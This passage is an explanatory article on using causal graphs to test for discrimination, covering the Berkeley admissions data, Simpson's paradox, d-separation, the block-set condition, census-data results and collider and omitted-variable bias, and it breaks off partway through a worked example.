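# Causal graphs in discrimination testing: choosing valid comparison groups and separating allowed from impermissible pathways

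## Group differences, explanations and causal graphs: the background

Analysts test for discrimination by comparing an institution's decisions about different groups, such as men and women, to try to establish whether group membership changed the outcome. The raw gap between two groups is seldom enough to show this, because the groups usually differ in other ways. For example, they may apply for different jobs or hold different qualifications. The gap can vanish or even change sign depending on which of these other attributes the analyst holds fixed. Analysts can use a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects, to make that choice explicit and work out its consequences.

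The best-known case is graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley, in the fall of 1973. Berkeley admitted about 44.2% of the 8,442 men who applied and about 34.6% of the 4,321 women (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, 2025). Chance could hardly produce so large a gap among so many applicants. In a 1975 *Science* paper, Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell compared men with women within each department, because each department chose its own students. Of the 85 departments compared, only four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, and six admitted significantly fewer men. Pooling the departmental results showed a small but statistically significant advantage for women.

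*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, an excerpt from a statistics textbook by Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), gives the figures for the six largest departments, which together drew over a third of all applicants. The last column here is the men's admission rate minus the women's, in percentage points.

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted | Men minus women |
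|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% | −20 |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% | −5 |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% | +3 |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% | −2 |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% | +4 |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% | −1 |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% | +15 |

The six departments together admitted men at a rate 15 points higher than women, yet four of the six admitted women at the higher rate, and the other two favoured men by three or four points. The overall gap arose because men and women applied to the departments in different proportions. Just over half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted more than 60% of their applicants. Only 133 of the 1,835 women applied there. The other 93% applied to departments that rejected roughly two-thirds of their applicants or more.

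### The terms of a group comparison

Sex is here the *protected attribute*, a characteristic on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment, and admission is the *decision*. The usual measure of a gap is the *risk difference*, the rate of positive decisions in one group minus the rate in the other. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Data Release*, write it as

ΔP|s = Pr(e⁺ | c⁺, s) − Pr(e⁺ | c⁻, s)

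where e⁺ is a positive decision, c⁺ and c⁻ are the two groups (men and women, say), and s is the subgroup within which the analyst makes the comparison. A *partition* is a division of the population into subgroups that share the same values on a chosen set of attributes. Partitioning the applicants by department yields the six separate risk differences in the table. Without a partition there is only one, of +15 points.

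An *explanatory attribute* is one said to account for part of a gap in a way that people accept as legitimate. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell treated the choice of department as explanatory. Ignoring such attributes can lead to what Zhang and colleagues would call reverse discrimination. Given the applications they received, Berkeley's departments could have equalised men's and women's overall admission rates only by admitting women at much higher rates than men who applied to the same department.

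### Simpson's paradox

The reversal at Berkeley is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population disappears or changes direction once an analyst divides the population into subgroups. The name comes from a paper that Edward Simpson published in 1951, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021), Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had described the phenomenon around the turn of the century. There is no mathematical puzzle in it. The overall admission rate for women is a weighted average of their rates in the various departments d, and the weights are the shares of women who applied to each:

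Pr(admitted | women) = Σ Pr(admitted | women, d) × Pr(d | women), summed over all departments d

The men's overall rate has the same form but different weights. A reversal therefore requires the partitioning attribute to be associated with both the group and the decision. If men and women had been distributed across the departments in the same proportions, an advantage for women in every department could not have become an overall disadvantage.

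To remove the effect of unequal weights, Freedman and colleagues weight both sexes' admission rates by each department's share of all 4,526 applicants. The weighted rate is 39% for men and 43% for women. This four-point difference depends heavily on department A, where only 108 women applied and 82% of them were admitted. Without that department, both rates are about 33%. The data from these six departments are good evidence that women fared no worse than men who applied to the same department, but fairly weak evidence of a general preference for women.

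### Direct and indirect discrimination

An unequal admission rate could prompt complaints of direct or indirect discrimination. *Direct discrimination* occurs when membership of a group itself affects the decision. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) gives the example of property owners who refuse to rent to a tenant from a racial minority. *Indirect discrimination* occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage. For example, a club that accepts only a driver's licence as proof of identity applies the same rule to everybody but excludes visually impaired people who cannot hold one.

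To separate direct from indirect discrimination, Žliobaitė imagines twins who share every characteristic except sex. If the twins would receive different decisions, the discrimination is direct. Redlining passes this test. Banks denied loans to residents of selected neighbourhoods, whatever their race, but those neighbourhoods had a much larger non-white population than average, so the policy harmed non-white people more. Žliobaitė therefore also requires that decision rates differ between groups only as far as characteristics other than the protected one justify. Working out how large a difference is justified is, in Žliobaitė's words, "non-trivial and very challenging".

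The departmental comparison at Berkeley is a rough twin test. It compares women with men who applied to the same department, so it bears on direct discrimination by the admissions committees. It is rough because it matches applicants only by department, and the published figures do not include their qualifications. If the women who applied to a given department were on average stronger candidates than the men, equal admission rates there would suggest discrimination. The comparison also cannot rule out indirect discrimination. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell attributed women's concentration in crowded fields to their earlier socialisation and education, and other scholars have disputed whether that makes the choice of department free of discrimination.

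### The Berkeley case as a causal graph

Whether to compare whole groups or subgroups depends on what causes what, which a table of figures does not show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two medical cases that could produce exactly the same numbers. In the first, sex influences both who takes a drug and who recovers, so an analyst who wants the drug's effect should compare men with men and women with women. In the second, a contraceptive pill promotes blood clots through a chemical in the blood but also prevents pregnancy, which also causes clots. An analyst who wants the pill's total effect must not hold pregnancy fixed, because preventing it is part of what the pill does.

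A causal graph sets down the missing assumptions. Each variable is a point in the diagram, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, and no series of arrows leads back to its own starting point. The usual graph for Berkeley has three arrows: from sex to department, from department to admission, and from sex straight to admission. Bhadane and colleagues express the same assumptions as equations:

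sex = f(U₁)

department = g(sex, U₂)

admission = h(sex, department, U₃)

Here f, g and h are functions that the graph leaves unspecified, and each U stands for everything else that influences the variable on the left. The three U terms are independent, which assumes that no outside factor influences more than one of the variables. Omitting an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because an arrow only allows for an influence, while omitting it rules the influence out. The order of events justifies some omissions. For example, an admission decision cannot affect the choice of department that came before it.

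*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) defines a *directed path* as a sequence of variables in which each has an arrow to the next. In the Berkeley graph, one directed path is the single arrow from sex to admission, and the other runs from sex through department to admission. The single arrow represents direct discrimination, but what counts as "direct" depends on which variables are in the graph. If a committee guessed applicants' sex from their personal statements and marked the women down, that influence would be part of the direct arrow in the three-variable graph, but an indirect path in a graph that included the personal statement.

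Department is a *mediator*, a variable that the protected attribute influences and that in turn influences the decision. When an analyst holds a mediator fixed, no influence passes along the path through it. For example, rain lengthens a car's braking distance by making the road wet, but if two roads are equally wet, it makes no difference whether the water came from rain or a street-cleaning lorry.

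A *common cause* has arrows to two other variables and makes them correlated, even if neither affects the other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who sleep in their clothes tend to wake up with a headache because drinking leads to both. Among people who drank the same amount, the association disappears. The statistician William Kruskal objected to the original Berkeley analysis because an applicant's state of residence might be a common cause, influencing both the choice of department and the chance of admission.

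A *collider* is a variable at which two arrows on a path meet. Holding it fixed has the opposite effect, because it creates an association between the collider's causes. For example, whether a car starts is a collider, since either a flat battery or an empty tank will stop it from starting. The two faults are unrelated among cars in general, but among cars that will not start, a full tank makes a flat battery much more likely.

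### Reading a graph with d-separation

The rule of *d-separation* combines these cases into a test that works on a graph of any size. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, a set of variables blocks a path if the path passes through a mediator or common cause that is in the set, or through a collider when neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in the set. If the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and the two are therefore statistically independent among people who have the same values for the variables in the set.

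Kruskal's objection shows the rule at work. Suppose that the committees paid no attention to sex, so that the direct arrow is absent, but that residence influenced both department and admission. Two paths then connect sex with admission:

sex → department → admission

sex → department ← residence → admission

If the analyst holds nothing fixed, influence passes from sex to admission through department, but the path that also runs through residence is blocked because department is a collider on it. Comparing applicants within departments blocks the first path and opens the second. If a department appeals especially to women and to Californians, for example, a man who applies there is more likely than a woman to be Californian, because his sex does not help explain his choice. If the committee prefers Californians, men will then do better in that department even though nobody has considered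 their sex. Holding residence fixed as well blocks the second path again, so department and residence together d-separate sex from admission.

Residence is at least something that a university can record. Bhadane and colleagues examined the harder case, in which the common cause of department and admission is unknown and may have any strength. Even then, a graph without the direct arrow puts a limit on the possible figures. For every department d,

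max Pr(d, admitted | s) + max Pr(d, rejected | s) ≤ 1

where s is sex and "max" means the larger of the men's and the women's value. The six-department figures satisfy this easily: the largest sum, for department C, is about 0.32. Bhadane and colleagues conclude that fairness is "undecidable" from these data, since graphs with and without the direct arrow can both reproduce them. In fact the pattern of applications made that verdict inevitable. Department C drew 12% of the men and 32% of the women, so its sum could not have exceeded 0.44 even if it had admitted every man and rejected every woman, and no other department could have come closer to 1. A hidden cause of unlimited strength can account for almost any set of decisions. To get an answer at all, an analyst has to argue about which hidden causes are plausible.

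A case like Berkeley's raises two questions. The first is which attributes the analyst may hold fixed. This is partly a technical matter. Given a graph, the block-set rule, which builds on d-separation, identifies the groupings that isolate the direct arrow from sex to admission, but defending the graph requires knowledge of how the institution works. The second question is which paths from sex to admission are acceptable. This is not a technical matter, because the graph shows the same path through department whether women preferred the crowded fields or the other departments had made them unwelcome.

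## Which groupings of applicants can reveal direct discrimination

Analysts were dividing gaps into an acceptable and an unacceptable part before they used causal graphs for the purpose. In the method that Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders proposed in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011), the analyst works out how large a gap the explanatory attribute would produce by itself, subtracts that from the overall gap, and counts the remainder as discrimination. For an explanatory attribute with values z,

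explained difference = Σ [Pr(z | men) − Pr(z | women)] × r(z), summed over all values z

where r(z) is the acceptance rate that men and women with the value z would both have had in the absence of discrimination. Nobody can observe r(z), so Žliobaitė and colleagues estimate it as the plain average of the men's rate and the women's rate at z.

In their invented example, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a university with two programmes. Of these, 800 women and 200 men apply to medicine, and the rest apply to computer science. Medicine accepts 15% of women and 25% of men, while computer science accepts 35% and 45%. Overall, 19% of the women and 41% of the men get in, a gap of 22 points. Averaging the men's and women's rates gives 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science, so the explained difference is (0.2 − 0.8) × 20% + (0.8 − 0.2) × 40%, or 12 points. That leaves 10 points of discrimination,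 which matches the gap within each programme.

The formula deliberately uses the plain average rather than each programme's actual acceptance rate, which was 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science. Using the actual rates would raise the explained difference to 15.6 points and leave only 6.4 points unexplained, even though both programmes favour men by ten points. Medicine's overall rate is low partly because most of its applicants are women and it discriminates against women, so using that rate would count some of the discrimination as explained.

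The formula's weakness is that it works for any attribute an analyst chooses. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave the choice to the law or a domain expert, requiring only that the attribute correlate with the protected attribute and carry objective information about the decision. In the Adult dataset, 1994 US census records often used to test such methods, the "relationship" attribute easily meets the statistical requirement and explains much of the income gap between men and women. But two of its values are "husband" and "wife", so it largely records sex. Qureshi et al. (2016) also rely on correlation when they call department at Berkeley both a confounding variable and an explanatory attribute because it correlates with gender and with admission. A mediator, a common cause and a consequence of the decision can all show these correlations, but an analyst who wants to isolate direct discrimination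 has to treat them differently.

### Two groupings of the same applicants

Zhang and colleagues use a made-up university to show what can go wrong. It admits students to computer science and electrical engineering and records each applicant's test score as low or high.

| Major | Test score | Women applying | Men applying | Admission rate for both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Low | 450 | 150 | 20% |
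| Computer science | High | 300 | 100 | 50% |
| Electrical engineering | Low | 150 | 450 | 40% |
| Electrical engineering | High | 100 | 300 | 70% |

Men and women with the same major and score have exactly the same chance of admission. Yet the university admits 370 of the 1,000 women and 470 of the 1,000 men, or 37% against 47%. (Zhang and colleagues print 46% for the men, but their own figures add up to 47%.)

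Suppose a rejected woman's lawyer groups the applicants by test score. Among low scorers, the university admits 25% of women and 35% of men. Among high scorers, it admits 55% of women and 65% of men. The ten-point gap in both groups looks like strong evidence of discrimination. But the gap disappears if the university's lawyer groups the same applicants by major. Computer science admits 32% of each sex, and electrical engineering admits 52%.

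The explained-difference formula gives a different result for each grouping. With major as the explanatory attribute, the explained difference is (0.25 − 0.75) × 32% + (0.75 − 0.25) × 52%, which is the whole ten points. With test score it is zero, because 60% of each sex scored low and the differences in brackets are therefore zero. Žliobaitė and colleagues require an explanatory attribute to correlate with sex, which would exclude test score here, but this requirement is not a reliable guide. It would allow an attribute such as whether the applicant later enrolled, which correlates with both sex and admission but is useless for this comparison. It would also discourage an analyst from looking at test scores in cases where, as a later example will show, only the scores reveal the discrimination.

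### The block-set condition

Zhang and colleagues use a condition on the causal graph instead of correlation. They assume that the graph is correct and has no hidden common causes, and they treat direct discrimination as the protected attribute's influence through the single arrow from it to the decision. They then look for groupings in which only that arrow can produce a difference between men and women.

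Suppose first that sex has no direct influence on admission. To picture this, the analyst deletes the arrow from sex to admission and leaves the rest of the graph as it was. Any remaining association between sex and admission has to travel along the other paths. If a set of attributes B d-separates sex from admission in this reduced graph, men and women with the same values b must have the same admission rate:

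Pr(e⁺ | c⁺, b) = Pr(e⁺ | c⁻, b)

If the rates in the data differ for some b, the supposition was false and the direct arrow must exist. The risk difference ΔP|b then measures the arrow's influence within that subgroup. If a set leaves another path open, the risk difference mixes the direct influence with any influence along that path.

D-separation in the reduced graph is not sufficient, because it would allow the analyst to hold fixed a consequence of the decision. Suppose a single major admits 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women with equal qualifications, and half of the admitted applicants of each sex enrol. Enrolment lies on no path between sex and admission, so adding it to the set does not break d-separation. But everyone who enrolled was admitted, so the gap among enrolled applicants would be zero however badly the university treated women. Among applicants who did not enrol, 30 of 70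 men and 20 of 80 women had offers, a gap of 18 points. Neither figure is the true gap of 20 points, because knowing whether someone enrolled reveals part of the decision.

A *block set* is therefore a set of attributes that contains no consequence of the decision and d-separates the protected attribute from the decision once the direct arrow between them is removed. Zhang and colleagues prove that a partition is meaningful for measuring direct discrimination if and only if a block set defines it.

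The example's graph has four arrows: sex to major, major to admission, test score to admission, and sex to admission. Deleting the last arrow leaves one path from sex to admission, through major. The two block sets are major alone and major together with test score, because each blocks this path. Test score alone is not a block set because it does not lie on the path. Among low scorers, three-quarters of the women but only a quarter of the men applied to computer science, the harder major to enter. This difference produced the rejected woman's ten-point gap.

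The condition closely resembles an older one for linear models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus an error term. Judea Pearl (2017) states it as the single-door criterion in *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals*. To measure the weight on the arrow from X to Y, the analyst looks for a set of variables Z that contains no descendant of Y and that d-separates X from Y in the graph without that arrow. The coefficient of X in a regression of Y on X and Z equals the weight if Z meets both requirements, and otherwise matches it only by rare coincidence. Pearl points out that Z usually has to include descendants of X. In discrimination testing, this means holding fixed mediators such as major, which would be a mistake when estimating the total effect of sex.

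The two conditions have the same form but are used to measure different things. In a linear model, the direct influence of X is the same for everyone, so every qualifying set yields the same number and one set is enough. But gaps in admission rates can differ between groups of applicants. If a committee favours men among weak applicants and women among strong ones, two valid block sets can lead to different conclusions.

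### Gaps that cancel out

Zhang and colleagues construct such a case for the same university and the same graph.

| Major | Test score | Women applying | Women admitted | Men applying | Men admitted | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Low | 450 | 30% | 150 | 36% | +6 |
| Computer science | High | 300 | 50% | 100 | 40% | −10 |
| Electrical engineering | Low | 600 | 40% | 200 | 45% | +5 |
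| Electrical engineering | High | 300 | 60% | 100 | 50% | −10 |

The university admits about 43% of each sex overall. Grouping applicants by major, which is a block set, also shows almost no difference between the sexes. Computer science admits 38.0% of women and 37.6% of men, and electrical engineering admits 46.7% of each. Only grouping by both major and score shows that sex affects every applicant's chances.

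Zhang and colleagues explain the cancellation with a lemma about weighted averages. Let Q be the set of the decision's direct causes, leaving out the protected attribute. Here these are major and test score. For any block set B,

ΔP|b = Σ Pr(q′ | b) × ΔP|q, summed over all values q′

where q′ stands for the values of those direct causes that B does not already hold fixed. The gap in a coarse subgroup is thus the average of the gaps in the finer subgroups inside it, weighted by their size. In computer science, 60% of applicants scored low and 40% high, so the gap is 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 10, or −0.4 points. In electrical engineering two-thirds scored low, and the gap is ⅔ × 5 − ⅓ × 10, which is exactly zero.

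The lemma holds only for block sets, which rule out the unequal weights that produced the reversal at Berkeley. If sex were still associated with another direct cause of the decision within a subgroup, the path from sex through that cause to the decision would be open, and the set would not be a block set. Averaging with equal weights can hide gaps in opposite directions, but it cannot create a gap where the finer subgroups have none.

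Comparing all men with all women holds nothing fixed and leaves the path through major open, so the comparison is not based on a block set. In this example, however, the same share of men and women, about 45%, applied to computer science. The open path therefore adds nothing to the overall gap of −0.2 points, which is a correct average of the four direct gaps. This is one of the rare coincidences that Pearl's criterion allows for, and an analyst could not have relied on it in advance.

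Zhang and colleagues read the gaps among low scorers as clear evidence of discrimination against women. They interpret the gaps among high scorers as either reverse discrimination against men or tokenism, in which a university deliberately rejects some strong men so that its totals look balanced. The admission rates are consistent with both explanations. In either case, a low-scoring woman who applied to computer science had a worse chance of admission than a comparable man, even though the totals were balanced. Zhang and colleagues therefore declare a dataset free of direct discrimination only if the gap stays below a threshold in every subgroup of every block set.

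### Why the direct causes are enough

With nine attributes besides the protected one and the decision, taking that literally would mean checking 512 possible sets, each with its own subgroups. Zhang and colleagues prove that the analyst needs to check only Q, the set of the decision's direct causes.

The first of the proof's two parts shows that Q is always a block set. Every path from sex to the decision, other than the direct arrow, ends with an arrow into or out of the decision. If the arrow points into the decision, the variable just before the decision is a direct cause. It belongs to Q and is not a collider on the path, so holding it fixed blocks the path. If the arrow points out of the decision, the path must contain a collider. Otherwise all its arrows would lead from the decision back to sex and form a loop with the direct arrow, which a causal graph does not allow. The collider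 nearest the decision is a consequence of the decision. Neither it nor anything downstream of it can be a direct cause of the decision, because that would also form a loop, so none of these variables is in Q and the path stays blocked. For the same reason, Q contains no consequence of the decision.

The other part follows from the lemma. If the gap is below the threshold in every subgroup of Q, every weighted average of those gaps is also below it, so no other block set can reveal a gap that reaches the threshold. If the gap reaches the threshold in some subgroup of Q, grouping by Q already provides the evidence. Adding attributes to Q does not help either, because they affect the decision only through the direct causes. In theory, the finer subgroups therefore show the same gaps with fewer people in each.

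The resulting algorithm is short:

1. Find the decision's direct causes in the graph and set aside the protected attribute.
2. For each combination q of their values, compute the size of the gap, |Pr(e⁺ | c⁺, q) − Pr(e⁺ | c⁻, q)|.
3. If any gap is as large as the threshold τ, stop and report discrimination.
4. If none is, certify the dataset as free of direct discrimination.

Most of the difficulty is in the first step. Zhang and colleagues use the PC algorithm, a standard procedure that infers a graph from data by repeatedly testing whether two variables are independent when others are held fixed. They note that the analyst needs only the part of the graph around the decision, which other procedures could find faster.

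The threshold is a legal choice. Zhang and colleagues set τ at 0.05, a five-point difference, and attribute the figure to British sex discrimination legislation of 1975. But Žliobaitė describes the British act as using the ratio of the two acceptance rates. US courts also use a ratio, on her account, and treat decisions as discriminatory if the protected group's rate is below 80% of the other group's. In the invented admissions data where the gaps cancel, all four subgroups meet the five-point test for discrimination, but their ratios are 83%, 80%, 89% and 83%, so none falls below the 80% line. At low acceptance rates, the two tests tend to disagree in the opposite direction. For example, rates of 2% and 4% differ by only two points, but their ratio is 50%.

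### Small subgroups

The theorem treats the dataset as the whole population, but real datasets are usually samples, and grouping people by the combination of all the direct causes can divide a sample into very small subgroups. Žliobaitė and colleagues had already noted that if every person is unique, there is nobody to compare anyone with, and the analyst will find no discrimination. To avoid this, they grouped broadly similar people into between five and sixteen clusters and treated the cluster as the explanatory attribute. This keeps the subgroups large, but people in the same cluster can still differ in major or test score, so the clusters are not guaranteed to block the indirect paths.

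Before subgroups become that small, chance produces large gaps in both directions. The certifying algorithm compares raw rates with τ without testing for statistical significance, so a chance gap in a single subgroup is enough for it to report discrimination. A certificate can also be wrong. Žliobaitė warns that a statistical test that finds no discrimination does not prove its absence, because the sample may be too small, and the same caution applies here.

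For such cases Zhang and colleagues offer a relaxed criterion. The analyst picks a proportion α and requires that the gap be below τ with probability at least α, instead of in every subgroup. Since the distribution of the gaps is unknown, they fall back on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite mean μ and standard deviation σ. The data pass if

1 − (σ² + μ²) / τ² ≥ α

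Checking Q is again enough. The mean gap, weighted by subgroup size, is the same for every block set, and the gaps vary most across Q's subgroups because every other block set averages over them.

Because the inequality holds for every distribution, it gives only a very weak guarantee for any particular one. The left-hand side is negative when σ exceeds τ, so with the five-point threshold a dataset can pass only if the standard deviation of the gaps is below five points. The relaxed criterion also does not separate sampling error from real differences in treatment. It allows a few large gaps whatever their cause, so a dataset can pass even if the institution treated a small subgroup of women badly.

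### Early results on census data

Zhang and colleagues published their tests in 2016, using two census datasets that were already standard in the field. The "decision" in the Adult data is whether a person has a high or low income, and in the Dutch census of 2001 it is whether a person works in a high-income or low-income occupation. Both outcomes result from the choices of many employers and of the workers themselves, rather than from an institution's decision. The tests are therefore better evidence of how the method behaves on real records than of discrimination by anyone in particular.

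For the Adult data, Zhang and colleagues reduced every attribute to two values, which cut the time to build the graph from about 75 minutes to under one. They told the PC algorithm that sex, age, race and native country come first, then education, then everything else. The resulting graph had an arrow from sex to income and made all nine remaining attributes direct causes of income. Those nine attributes define 512 possible subgroups, of which 376 contained people in the data. Across these 376, the gap between men and women ranged from −85 to +67 points. It was above +5 in 90 subgroups and below −5 in 49, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the dataset contains discrimination.

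Chance could account for much of this. Zhang and colleagues report 65,123 records, an average of 173 per occupied subgroup. (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, list only 48,842 for the same dataset, which would make the subgroups smaller.) If a subgroup had 173 people, half of them women, and the same forces determined men's and women's incomes, giving each person a 25% chance of a high income, the standard error of the gap would be about 6.6 points. Chance alone would then produce a gap of more than five points, in either direction, roughly 45% of the time. In the actual data, 139 of 376 subgroups, or 37%, had gaps that large. This is only a rough comparison, because real subgroups vary a lot in size and income, but a labour market without sex discrimination would almost certainly have failed the same test.

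Chance, rather than discrimination, may also explain why 90 subgroups favour men and only 49 favour women. In a subgroup with many men, only three women and a high-income rate of 10% for both sexes, most likely none of the women has a high income, which gives a gap of about +10 points. Occasionally one does, and the gap is about −23 points. This produces many modest gaps in favour of men and a few large ones in favour of women. The reported figures fit this pattern fairly well, since the most extreme gap favours women and the mean is only 0.4 points.

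The spread of the gaps gives some reason to think that chance does not explain all of them. Their standard deviation was 12.9 points. If Zhang and colleagues weighted it by subgroup size, as their theorem requires, chance would produce only about half that spread in subgroups with equal numbers of men and women, though more where the numbers are unequal. Some real differences in both directions are therefore plausible, but the published summary does not show which subgroups have them. The relaxed criterion does not help, because even with a threshold of 15 points it guarantees only that about 26% of the gaps are smaller, whereas a simple count shows that 63% of the subgroups have gaps within five points.

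The Dutch result does not have this problem. In its graph, the only direct causes of occupation besides sex were education level and age, so the 60,421 people fell into 12 subgroups. In every subgroup, men were more likely than women to be in a high-income occupation, by between 6.2 and 43.5 percentage points, with a mean of 22.2. The standard error in a subgroup of average size would be about 1.4 points, so sampling error cannot explain this pattern.

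The Dutch subgroups are large because the list of direct causes is short, so how much of the gap is direct discrimination depends on whether that list is complete. Žliobaitė and colleagues had identified economic activity, along with age and education, as explaining part of the gap in the same census. Zhang and colleagues placed economic activity in the same time tier as occupation, so the PC algorithm had to infer from the data alone which, if either, influences the other. If economic activity directly affects occupation, and men and women differ in it, then education and age are not a block set and the 12 gaps include some indirect influence.

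The selection of records may also affect the size of the gaps. Waller and colleagues list 189,725 records for the Dutch census. Žliobaitė and colleagues removed minors, people of unknown profession and several middle-level professions, leaving 60,420 records, and Zhang and colleagues almost certainly used this reduced file. Its figures compare the top of the occupational scale with the bottom, and including the middle could change the gaps.

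### What happens to indirect influence

Even with a correct graph and large subgroups, the method is limited by its design. To isolate the direct arrow, a block set has to stop all influence along every other path, so the method cannot count any of that influence as discrimination. Zhang, Wu and Wu, who developed the method, acknowledged soon afterwards in *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal* that earlier studies built on causal graphs "cannot deal with indirect discrimination". In their example, race influences a loan decision along three paths: directly, through the applicant's zip code, and through income. Zip code and income are the only other direct causes of the decision. Suppose that the lender ignores race but redlines certain districts. Within any zip code and income band, applicants of all races have the same chance of a loan, so the policy passes here just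 as it passes the twin test. The algorithm correctly certifies the decisions as free of direct discrimination, although residents of the redlined districts still cannot borrow.

In the simplest graphs, the analyst can include zip code's influence in the gap by no longer holding zip code fixed, while still holding income fixed to block the path that the lender can defend. This does not work in general. Shimokawa (2025), in *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression*, shows for linear models that blocking all the unwanted paths is enough to isolate the direct arrow but can fail to isolate an indirect path. Suppose that race affects income only through zip code, because some districts have worse schools and fewer jobs. People with the same income then tend to come from similar districts, so holding income fixed partly holds zip code fixed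 as well. The analyst will therefore underestimate how much of the influence of race passes through zip code.

The chapter *Direct and Indirect Effects* takes its guideline for whom to compare from a 1996 US appeals court case, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*. The test in that case was what would have happened if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". A block set puts that test into practice. *Uncovering Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024) calls the person an applicant is compared with under this test the *ceteris paribus* comparator. It argues for a *mutatis mutandis* comparator instead, who may also differ in ways that group membership brings about. For a Black applicant from a redlined district, the first is a white applicant from the same district with the same income, a comparison that treats the address as unrelated to race. The second is a white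 applicant with the address and income that the Black applicant would probably have had if white.

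## How a plausible grouping can hide or invent discrimination

The block-set condition assumes that the analyst has drawn the right graph and has data on every variable that must be held fixed. In practice, some causes go unrecorded, so a grouping that looks sensible can show discrimination where there is none or hide it where it exists.

### Hidden ability and the choice of department

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply to a university with one hard department and one easy one. Half of each sex have high ability, which the admissions committees can judge but the analyst cannot observe. All the men and the 50 high-ability women apply to the hard department, and the other 50 women apply to the easy one. Both departments admit 60% of high-ability applicants and 20% of low-ability applicants, regardless of sex.

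The university admits 40% of the men and 40% of the women. In the hard department, however, the women who apply all have high ability and the men have mixed ability, so it admits 60% of the women and 40% of the men. An analyst who groups applicants by department will find a 20-point bias against men that does not exist. Data from the easy department cannot correct this error, because no men applied there.

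The graph shows what went wrong:

sex → department ← ability → admission

Gender and ability both affect which department a person applies to, so department is a collider. The overall comparison of men and women is therefore correct, but comparing them within a department opens the path between gender and ability. Among applicants to the hard department, every woman has high ability.

The same grouping can hide real discrimination. Suppose the hard department's committee starts marking women down, so that it admits only 40% of the high-ability women. It now admits 40% of each sex and looks fair. The disparity appears only in the overall rates, which are 30% for women and 40% for men.

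The overall comparison works here only because a given applicant has the same chance of admission in either department. At Berkeley, department did affect an applicant's chances, so the graph also needs an arrow from department to admission. Holding department fixed then blocks the path that runs through department to admission but opens the path that runs through ability, so no grouping that leaves out ability will work.

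Kruskal's objection to the Berkeley analysis had this form, with state of residence in place of ability. He gave Bickel the example of an invented university whose departments openly discriminated, although their admission rates for men and women looked fair. Pearl later used the exchange to argue that an analyst who holds a mediator fixed must also hold fixed any common cause of the mediator and the outcome. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell had explicitly assumed that men and women who applied to the same discipline did not differ in ability or other relevant qualities. The invented example shows how this assumption can fail if men and women choose departments differently, even if they are equally able in general.

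The size of the error is easy to calculate if ability has the same effect on both sexes' chances:

error = [Pr(high | women, department) − Pr(high | men, department)] × effect of high ability on admission

In the hard department this is (1 − 0.5) × 40, or 20 points. An analyst can use the formula to judge whether a suspected hidden cause could matter. In Berkeley's department A, women's admission rate was 20 points higher than men's. A hidden cause with two values could explain this whole gap only if the proportion of applicants with the favourable value were at least 20 points higher among the women than among the men. The difference in proportions would have to be much larger unless the hidden cause almost decided admission by itself. Since so few women applied there, strong self-selection among them is quite possible.

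### A legitimate cause missing from the data

Analysts more often worry about a simpler problem, *omitted-variable bias*, which arises when a legitimate cause of the decision differs between groups and the analyst fails to hold it fixed. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, give the example of a lender who considers payment history when the data do not include it. The graph has a path that the analyst leaves open:

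race → payment history → loan

Suppose that among applicants with the same income, 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants have a clean payment history. The lender ignores race and approves 90% of applicants with a clean history and 40% of the rest. It therefore approves 80% of the white applicants and 70% of the Black applicants. The ten-point gap is again the 20-point difference in payment history multiplied by the 50-point effect of a clean history on approval.

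An omitted cause can also hide discrimination if the group that suffers it is better qualified in some unrecorded way. Jung and colleagues call the problem "the rule rather than the exception" because nobody can measure everything that influences a decision.

Holding as much as possible fixed can create bias, even though it is the obvious remedy. Analysts usually do this with regression, which fits an equation to all the data and so avoids dividing people into tiny subgroups. A regression that includes every recorded attribute, known as a kitchen-sink regression, risks including a collider. It also has a drawback that the legal scholar Ian Ayres named *included-variable bias*.

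### Attributes unrelated to the decision's purpose

Ayres's argument starts from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which kept most of its Black employees from being considered. The Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and ruled the requirement unlawful because of its *disparate impact*, the US term for indirect discrimination. Ayres points out that a regression that held the diploma fixed would have shrunk the estimated racial gap, even though the diploma requirement was what was at issue.

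A later paper by the same group, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, turns this into a small model. Half the employees are Black and half are white, and half have a diploma. Race and diploma have a correlation ρ, which is negative if fewer Black employees have one. Experience E is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to either. The company promotes nobody without a diploma, and promotes people who have one with probability E. The average gap between Black and white employees is then

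- zero, among employees with the same experience and the same diploma status
- ρ/2, among employees with the same experience

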